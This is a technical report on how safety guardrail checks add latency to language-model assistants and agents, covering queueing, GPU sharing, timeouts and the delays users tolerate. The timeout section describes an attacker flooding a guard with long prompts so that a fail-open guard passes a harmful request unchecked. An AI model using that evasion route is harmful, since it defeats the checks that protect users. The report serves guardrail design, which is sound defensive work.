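When a request goes through several independent checks, the chance that at least one exceeds its own P99 latency is 4.9 per cent for five checks and 18.2 per cent for twenty. To keep that chance at 1 per cent, an operator has to use each check's P99.8 instead with five checks, or its P99.95 with twenty. Average latency also rises with the number of checks, even when they run in parallel. Five parallel checks with exponentially distributed times and means of 20 ms take about 46 ms on average, compared with 20 ms for one check and 100 ms for five in series.

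*The Tail at Scale* (2013), by Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso, explains why large online services are often slow when a request depends on many servers. In their example, each server is slow for one request in 100, and a page that needs replies from 100 servers is slow 63 per cent of the time. One of their remedies is to resend a late request to a second server and use whichever reply comes first. This works for a guard if the first server is busy or faulty, but a very long prompt will be slow on both.

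The 4.9 and 18.2 per cent figures assume that delays in different checks are independent. If the same long prompts slow every check, the delays fall on the same few requests, and the share of requests delayed stays closer to 1 per cent.

### Sharing a processor with the main model

An operator can save money by running the guard on the same GPU as the main model, but the two then compete for processing time. If the guard takes 33 ms to process a prompt, it can delay the next token of every answer in progress by about 33 ms.

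The guard also uses up spare capacity. In the one-at-a-time model, the mean response time is the time on an idle machine divided by the share of time the processor is free. Suppose the main model keeps the processor 85 per cent busy and the guard's work raises this to 95 per cent. The free share falls from 15 to 5 per cent, so the mean response time triples, although the guard uses only a tenth of the processor's time. Batching reduces this effect, but an operator who measured the guard on an idle processor would not see it.

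Memory can run out as well. A guard with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB that could otherwise hold the key-value caches of users' requests. With less room for caches, the server can handle fewer requests at once, and a queue forms sooner. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, found that guards based on language models generally need more memory, while some lighter methods, such as PromptGuard, need almost none.

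A guard built into the main model doesn't need a second copy of anything, but it still interrupts the processor. *PGuard* (2026) attributes the delay from such a guard partly to repeatedly launching small programs on the processor and waiting for data to move between the processor and the host computer. PGuard calculates risk scores only at selected tokens and transfers data in the background, so the model stops less often. ADTGuard, by contrast, scores every token and makes the model wait.

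Operators can also limit competition for a processor by partitioning it, setting quotas or moving jobs to other machines. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) tested a controller that combines these methods, using a 7B model that shared hardware with other jobs. The controller cut P99 TTFT by 12 to 15 per cent and reduced throughput by at most 5 per cent. This improvement is modest, so a guard with a tight latency budget probably needs its own processor, although the other jobs in the test weren't guards.

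### Calls to outside services

A guard hosted on another company's servers adds a network round trip plus any time spent queueing there. An input check adds this delay once. An output check on a streamed answer may add it for every chunk. If an answer arrives in 1,000 chunks and each waits 5 ms for a round trip, the network alone adds 5 seconds.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that PayPal designed to handle heavy traffic and several checks per request. The gateway carries the company's requests to outside language models. A separate service checks identity, permissions and budgets before each request goes out. Code inside the gateway handles the streamed answer, so by default no chunk waits for a call to another process. In a test with a simulated model, the gateway's core functions added a median of 4 ms and a P99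 of 11 ms at more than 2,200 requests a second, on two machines with four virtual processors each. Heavy traffic doesn't have to cause long delays if each request needs little work and the machines have spare capacity. A check that runs its own model would need more work per request and more spare capacity.

A central gateway can still become a bottleneck for streaming because it has to forward many small messages per answer. *ExaServe* (2026) sent 110 requests a second per machine through central proxies on a supercomputer. On a few machines, latency was similar with and without streaming. As the system grew towards 256 machines, the proxies became saturated and streamed answers became about ten times slower, while answers sent whole still arrived on time. These proxies only forwarded text, so proxies that also inspected it would presumably saturate at a lower request rate.

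### When a check doesn't finish in time

A timeout limits how long a request can wait for a verdict. Suppose the timeout for the 20 ms check is 500 ms. In the one-at-a-time model, about four checks in a million exceed it at 25 requests a second, and 8 per cent do at 45 requests a second. When a check times out, the software has to either let the request through unchecked (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

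Failing open keeps the assistant available, but it leaves 8 per cent of requests unchecked at the busiest time of day. An attacker can also create the busy period by flooding the guard with long prompts, and send a harmful request among them. If the guard fails closed, the same flood blocks ordinary users instead.

Sasidharan and colleagues designed PayPal's gateway to respond differently depending on which part fails. It refuses a request if the access-control service is down or a data-protection check can't finish, because they consider a rule worthless if it silently stops applying during an outage. If the metrics service fails, traffic continues as normal. New spending limits first run in shadow mode, where they are checked but not enforced.

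If the main guard times out, the software could fall back on a fast pattern filter, or let the model answer without using any tools. Either would be reasonable for the handbook assistant, whose worst mistake is a bad answer. For an assistant that moves money, refusing the request is safer.

Retries can turn a short overload into a long one. If users resend one request in ten, the rate rises from 45 to 49.5 requests a second, and the mean time for the 20 ms check rises from 200 ms to 2 seconds. More checks then time out, causing more retries. The guard should drop any check whose request has already timed out, or it will waste its remaining capacity on verdicts the assistant can no longer use.

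### Agents that need dozens of checks

An agent may take many steps to finish a task, and each step can need its own checks. Suppose a task has 40 steps, with one blocking check on each tool call and another on each result. The 80 checks add 2 seconds at 25 ms each and 8 seconds at 100 ms each. Queueing matters more here than for a single question. The check that takes 20 ms when idle would add 1.6 seconds to the task with no queue and 16 seconds at 45 requests a second. If slow checks are independent, 55 per cent of tasks include at least one check slower than its P99 latency.

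Checks can take longer as a task goes on. If an agent produces 500 tokens at each of 40 steps and a guard rereads the whole history once per step, the guard reads 410,000 tokens to check 20,000. At 33 ms per 1,000 tokens, this takes 13.5 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds if the guard read each token once. Reusing cached computations avoids most of the extra time.

Some agents divide a task among several subagents that work at the same time. This shortens the task but creates bursts of guardrail checks. If ten subagents each request a 20 ms check at the same moment and the guard handles them one at a time, the last subagent waits 200 ms for its verdict.

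In December, NVIDIA (2026) published measurements for this kind of workload on its own Groq 3 LPX hardware. It tested decision models, which return one decision with probabilities instead of writing text. NVIDIA expects a system that checks every message, model response and tool call to need tens or even hundreds of decisions in a single agent session. Compared with hardware that it describes as common in the cybersecurity industry, NVIDIA reports these improvements:

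| Model | Reported improvement |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Median latency 11 times lower, P95 26 times lower |
| ModernBERT | Latency about 17 times lower |
| Clef 27B | About 30 times faster with inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens |

These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the ratios come from a summary that NVIDIA labels as AI-generated and possibly incomplete. The main text of the post and NVIDIA's press release both give a speed-up of "up to 20x", which is hard to reconcile with the factor of 30 for Clef. The press release names CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare among the companies that saw this speed-up.

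NVIDIA also reports a P95 within 2 per cent of the median, because the hardware runs each model on a fixed schedule. If that figure holds for the Gemma test, the P95 on the older hardware was about 2.4 times its median, so much of the improvement was in the tail. A fixed schedule doesn't prevent queues, though. If the server handles one check at a time and each takes exactly 20 ms, a check still averages 110 ms, including waiting time, at 45 requests a second.

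The time an agent saves from faster checks depends on how long each check took before. Making checks 11 times faster would cut the delay for 80 of them from 8 seconds to 0.7 if each took 100 ms, and from 2 seconds to 0.2 if each took 25 ms. If every check needed a 10 ms round trip to reach the hardware, the network would add 0.8 seconds in both cases.

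## How much delay users and operators accept

An operator can judge a guard's delay by whether users notice it, whether those who notice it tolerate or even prefer it, and whether it fits within a service target, which is the response time the operator has promised.

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on whether it is judged by the operator's target, by what users notice or by what they like. If 99 per cent of an assistant's answers start within 490 ms and the operator has promised 500, a check that adds 20 ms to every request breaks the promise, although hardly any user could detect it. An operator that promises spoken replies within seven seconds could meet that target every time and still annoy most users. A nine-second wait for written advice would fail most service targets, yet in one experiment people rated the answers more highly after nine seconds than after two. Uber's "transparency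 budget" combines the first two standards, because it is a target chosen to keep users from noticing the guard.

### Limits from before chatbots

Many design guides give three limits for response times: 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds. The software usability specialist Jakob Nielsen published them in 1993. On his site UX Tigers, he still says that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous. The blog post *response times* quotes his other two limits. One second is about as long as a person can wait without losing their train of thought, and 10 seconds is about as long as they will stay focused on the exchange.

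Estimates of acceptable delay go back to *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968). Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, listed 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer and estimated an acceptable delay for each. He estimated that a computer should respond to a key press within 0.1 seconds, acknowledge a routine request within two seconds and acknowledge a complex one within five, but could take 15 seconds to load a program. He thought people could wait longer after finishing a step, such as finding a number in the phone book, because they had less to hold in memory.

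Miller called these figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted others to verify them with experienced users doing real work. According to an article in Web Performance Calendar, Nielsen took some of his numbers from Miller, so the two are not fully independent sources.

Both were also writing about software that didn't stream text. A chatbot's user waits for the first word, then for each later word, and then for the end of the answer. The 10-second limit might apply while the screen is blank, but it is little help in judging a 20-second answer that the user is already reading.

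### Noticing an extra 50 or 500 ms

Whether people notice a guard depends partly on how long they were waiting without it. Miller cites laboratory tests in which people compared the intervals between clicks. With intervals of 2 to 4 seconds, they judged correctly 75 per cent of the time when the difference was 8 per cent. They were more sensitive at 0.6 to 0.8 seconds and less sensitive above 4 seconds. Applied to a guard, those results give these rough estimates:

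| Wait without the guard | Smallest change people could detect | Extra 50 ms | Extra 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | just under 30 ms | detectable | detectable |
| 2 s | 160 ms | too small | detectable |
| 10 s | 1 to 1.5 s | too small | too small |

The people in those tests gave the clicks their full attention, so chatbot users would probably need a larger difference to notice it. The wait for a chatbot's reply also varies. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports how long a chat tool took to show the first text of a streamed reply. Depending on the set-up, the median was between 0.55 and 2.04 seconds, and the 95th percentile was between 0.67 and 20.30 seconds. When waits vary by several seconds, users are unlikely to notice an extra 50 ms.

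People are more sensitive to delay when they control something directly. Another article in Web Performance Calendar describes a 2017 experiment by Forch, Franke, Rauh and Krems, in which people using a mouse could detect delays of 34 to 137 ms, with an average of 65 ms. This doesn't show that people would notice a guardrail that adds 50 ms to a chatbot's response, because they would have to tell a 450 ms wait from a 400 ms one, whereas a mouse user expects the screen to move with their hand.

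### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on delay in written answers. The researchers analysed results from 240 adults in the United States who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person did three tasks with GPT-4o and was assigned a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first token, which stayed the same throughout. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor. The text then arrived at 25 tokens a second.

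About half of the participants did creation tasks. They wrote a slogan, thought up classroom activities and filled in the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, such as helping a coworker who couldn't concentrate at home or weighing a promotion against a new job.

People sent about as many prompts, copied about as much text and started about as many new chats with a 20-second delay as with a two-second one. The type of task mattered more than the delay. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

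The delay affected how participants rated the answers. On a seven-point scale, thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness averaged 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, and the 20-second group didn't differ significantly from either. Clarity, relevance, understanding, trust and reported workload didn't change significantly with the delay.

About 27 per cent of the 2-second group said they noticed a delay, compared with 66 per cent of the 9-second group and 82 per cent of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed one, about 45 per cent said it had little or no effect, and 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. A few were frustrated or suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits.

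The differences in ratings are small, and the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) could more easily be due to chance than the result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007). There were seven ratings. If delay affected none of them and the ratings were independent, there would still be a 30 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

The setting may also partly explain why behaviour did not change. Participants earned $4 for finishing all three tasks, so they had a reason to stay, whereas a customer asking about a late parcel can give up or phone someone.

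The experiment can't show what an extra 50 or 500 ms would do, because the smallest difference between groups was seven seconds. Tan and colleagues also kept participants whose median wait was up to 20 per cent longer than intended, so someone in the 2-second group could typically have waited 2.4 seconds. If thoughtfulness rose linearly between 2 and 9 seconds, an extra 500 ms would raise it by about 0.02 points, but nobody knows whether the relationship is linear.

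Tan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with interactive charts, in which adding 500 ms to every action led people to explore less of the data and learn less from it. A person using a chart may act every few seconds, so the delays add up and interrupt their thinking more often than a single wait before a language model's long answer would.

### Slowing an assistant on purpose

Tan and colleagues suggest that designers could adjust delay, and that a writing assistant might deliberately pace its replies. They also see an ethical problem with this, because people took a longer wait as evidence of more thought even though the same model wrote the answers at every speed. A deliberate pause could therefore make people trust an answer more than it deserves, and novices may be especially vulnerable. The researchers connect this to "performative deliberation", a term for interfaces that simulate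 mental effort, and warn that even a short artificial delay could be risky in healthcare or finance.

They suggest telling users about intentional delays or letting them control the pace. They think delays from genuine computation may need little justification. A guard's delay does come from genuine computation, but someone who waits nine seconds while a safety model examines their question may wrongly assume that the assistant spent the time on the answer. A label such as "Checking your request" would correct that impression without adding to the wait.

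Waiting made the answers seem more thoughtful without improving them, so the higher ratings for delayed answers don't justify a slow guardrail. An operator who can tolerate a few extra seconds of delay should use them for a more accurate check.

### Silence in a spoken conversation

People seem to tolerate waiting much less in speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality. The characters began their replies after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. A 1.5-second character was the favourite of 57 per cent, and a 6.5-second one was the least favourite of 61 per cent, when each figure would have been about a third if speed hadn't mattered.

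This result seems to contradict the experiment with written answers, but two differences between the studies could explain why. One is that people read meaning into silence in conversation. Miller thought that a gap of more than four seconds between two people becomes embarrassing because it suggests that the conversation has broken down. The other is that the participants in virtual reality experienced all three speeds and could compare them, while each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one. When an operator adds a slow guard to an existing assistant, its regular users can also compare speeds, because they remember how quickly it used to answer.

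Maslych and colleagues sensibly recommend keeping delays below 4 seconds, but they tested only three delays (1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds), which is too few to locate a threshold that precisely. When no gesture or sound filled the wait, participants rated the 4-second characters as slower to respond than the 1.5-second ones. Their impression of a character and their willingness to talk to it again fell significantly only between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds, so the decline could begin well before 4 seconds or somewhat after it. The experiment couldn't test delays shorter than about 1.5 seconds because the system needed that long to produce a reply.

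Some characters made a thinking gesture and said a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" during the wait. This made the 4.0- and 6.5-second replies seem faster, but it didn't significantly improve engagement or the character's perceived competence. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect on any rating. A voice assistant could say a short phrase during an occasional slow check, but users would probably still prefer a faster reply.

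### Slow text and pauses partway through

A guard that checks output can also slow the text down or interrupt it. In *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) name real-time safety filtering as one cause of uneven delivery in live services. More than 70 people took part in their study and gave about 15,000 usable ratings of short streamed answers. The answers arrived at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 seconds per token, with a pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds at the start or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Some answers also contained deliberate errors or padding.

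Ratings were highest at 0.01 seconds per token and fell sharply at 0.1 seconds. Opinions varied most at 0.05 seconds, the handbook assistant's speed. Most people tolerated a 3-second pause, but pauses of 5 and 7 seconds clearly lowered ratings. A pause a quarter or three quarters of the way through a response was slightly worse than one in the middle.

Content mattered more than speed. Overall scores correlated at 0.93 with content ratings and 0.47 with responsiveness ratings. The gap is partly due to the study's design, because answers with serious factual errors are easy to mark down. The results suggest that a guard that damages a correct answer will usually do more harm than one that delays it a little, but they don't show how people would choose between a good answer and a slightly better one that arrives later.

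Every answer in the experiment included a pause of at least three seconds, so Guo and colleagues couldn't measure how much more people would have liked uninterrupted text. Most guards cause much shorter delays. The 36 ms check in Yu and colleagues' simulation is about 80 times shorter than the shortest pause in *QoNext*. Slowing output from 0.01 to 0.05 seconds per token adds 40 ms per token, whereas ADTGuard added about 2.3 ms. The *QoNext* results are more relevant to a cascade that pauses an answer midway for a check lasting several seconds.

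### What people do on live services

People may behave differently when they have their own questions and can leave at any time. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where two anonymous models answer the same question side by side and visitors vote for the better answer. Congestion at the companies supplying the models slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to the question, so the study was close to an experiment.

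About 23 per cent of visitors asked a second question. Doubling the time to a complete answer lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations, and the share barely changed across the rest, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. In WildChat, a collection of millions of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the researchers also found that delays made people less likely to continue.

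A guard that adds 500 ms to a 20-second answer lengthens the wait by only 2.5 per cent, so these results give little reason to expect a measurable loss. They are less informative about full buffering, because Chen and colleagues measured the time to the last piece of the answer, which full buffering hardly changes, rather than how long the visitor waited before any text appeared.

Slower answers didn't win noticeably more votes. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait, so if voters favored slower answers for seeming more thoughtful, the effect was small. This doesn't refute Tan and colleagues' finding, because they delayed only the first word.

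The compar:IA study also suggests that full buffering may make users judge answers more harshly. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared almost at once, instead of streaming a new one. When the same texts were shown both ways, they won 57 per cent of their decisive votes when streamed and 29 per cent when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the sudden version superficial or incorrect more often.

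A fully buffered answer also appears all at once, and users might judge it more harshly for that reason alone. The comparison with the stored answers isn't exact, because those took a median of 0.3 seconds and usually appeared beside an answer that was still arriving. A buffered answer comes after a long wait and normally appears alone. The operator could release the approved text gradually, but the answer would then finish later, and the gradual release would resemble the staged effort that worries Tan and colleagues.

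Users may accept a longer wait if they get something better for it. Ntimane and Cunha (2026), in *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search*, tested a re-ranker in the live assistant of QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace. A language model had to score each candidate home before the assistant could show its results, yet clicks on listings rose by 5.3 per cent and scheduled visits by 4.8 per cent. Any extra wait came with the better ranking, so the test doesn't show that waiting was harmless, and the gains might have been larger without it. The delay from a safety guard is harder to justify to users, because most of them ask harmless questions and see no improvement in return.

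*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes a field study on the social network X that added about 3 seconds to the first load of a person's feed. In a survey afterwards, 24 of 1,256 participants (1.9 per cent) mentioned the delay. In the chatbot experiment, 27 per cent noticed a 2-second wait, but everyone there had to answer a direct question about it. Chatbot users also wait on every turn, whereas a feed scrolls freely after it loads.

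The clearest evidence would come from a trial that randomly added a short delay for some users of a working assistant and recorded what they did. There appears to be no such published trial, so estimates of the effect of an extra 50 or 500 ms have to rely on evidence from other settings. An operator with enough traffic could run one by adding the guard's delay without the guard, which would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of wrong refusals. If 23 per cent of users normally ask a second question, the trial would need roughly 110,000 conversations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of half a percentage point.

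### From a service target to a guard's share

Operators usually write their promises as service level objectives (SLOs). An SLO specifies a metric, a percentile, a threshold and a measurement period. Gaikwad gives as examples a P99 TTFT below 500 ms and a P95 TPOT below 50 ms, but doesn't propose them as universal limits, since different applications need different ones.

If an assistant has a P99 latency of 400 ms without a guard, and a blocking guard has a P99 of 100 ms, as many as 2 per cent of requests could miss a 500 ms target. P99s can't simply be added, so subtracting the assistant's P99 from the target doesn't reliably show how much time is left for the guard.

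A safer method is to divide the permitted failures as well as the time. The operator could require the assistant to finish its part within 400 ms and the guard within 100 ms, each for 99.5 per cent of requests. At most 0.5 per cent of requests can then exceed each limit, so at least 99 per cent will meet the 500 ms target, whether or not the same requests are slow in both. The method is cautious, and a test of the whole system may show that a slower guard would also meet the target.

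If an input check starts at the same time as the model and doesn't slow it down, each can take up to 500 ms for 99.5 per cent of requests. The check then has five times as long as it would if it ran before the model, without changing the latency promised to users.

A delay can break a latency target without bothering users. Suppose an assistant has a P95 TPOT of 49 ms against a limit of 50 ms. ADTGuard's extra 2.3 ms per token would exceed the limit, but a reader would hardly notice the text slowing from 20.4 to 19.5 tokens a second. Full buffering would meet the same target if the operator measured TPOT at the user's screen, because the tokens would all arrive together after the wait. The operator therefore needs a separate target for the time to the first visible word.

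An operator with several targets can measure the share of requests that meet all of them. Gaikwad calls this share the attainment rate and multiplies it by throughput to get goodput. A server that completes 100 requests a second with 99 per cent attainment has a goodput of 99 requests a second. If a guard lowers attainment to 90 per cent, goodput falls to 90, even if throughput stays the same. Refused requests need a separate count, as they do for average latency.

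### Four example budgets

The targets and times below are invented examples. Each stage takes a fixed time to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real budget would need a percentile for each.

| Use | Target | Without a guard | Left for guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | First sound within 1.5 s | 1.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Streamed chat | First word within 1 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Document search | First word within 3 s | 0.4 s | 2.6 s |
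| Overnight batch | 100,000 answers within 8 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |

The voice assistant takes 0.4 seconds to recognise speech, 0.6 to write its first sentence and 0.2 to turn that sentence into sound, and the network adds 0.1. A 50 ms input check adds no delay because it can run while the model writes. A 40 ms check on the first sentence must finish before the assistant speaks, so the user hears the reply after 1.34 seconds. If a suspicious sentence also needs a two-second check, the reply starts after 3.34 seconds. That misses the target but stays under the 4 seconds that Maslych and colleagues recommend, and a short spoken phrase could fill part of the wait.

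In the streamed chat, a blocking input check takes 50 ms, which moves the model's first token to 650 ms. Suppose the model writes a token every 50 ms and the software holds back each chunk for a 40 ms output check. A ten-token chunk takes another 450 ms to fill, so the first text appears at 1,140 ms, which is too late. With a seven-token chunk, it appears at 990 ms, which is just early enough. Filling the chunk takes far longer than checking it, so a faster guard would help less than a smaller chunk.

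The document search uses the same two-second assistant as the earlier comparison of retrieval defences. A one-second target would allow only the filter or the re-ranker. The three-second target also allows rewriting every answer. Isolation and leave-one-out meet the three-second target if the server can generate all the answers at once, but leave-one-out in two rounds takes too long.

Nobody waits for any single answer in the overnight job, so only the total amount of work matters. A two-second check on each of 100,000 answers takes 200,000 seconds of processing. If the checks start after the main job has finished, finishing them in the remaining two hours takes 28 workers. If they start as soon as the first answers are ready, seven workers are enough. A cascade that runs a 10 ms check on every answer and a two-second check on 5 per cent of them takes 11,000 seconds, which one worker could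 finish in just over three hours while the main job was still running.
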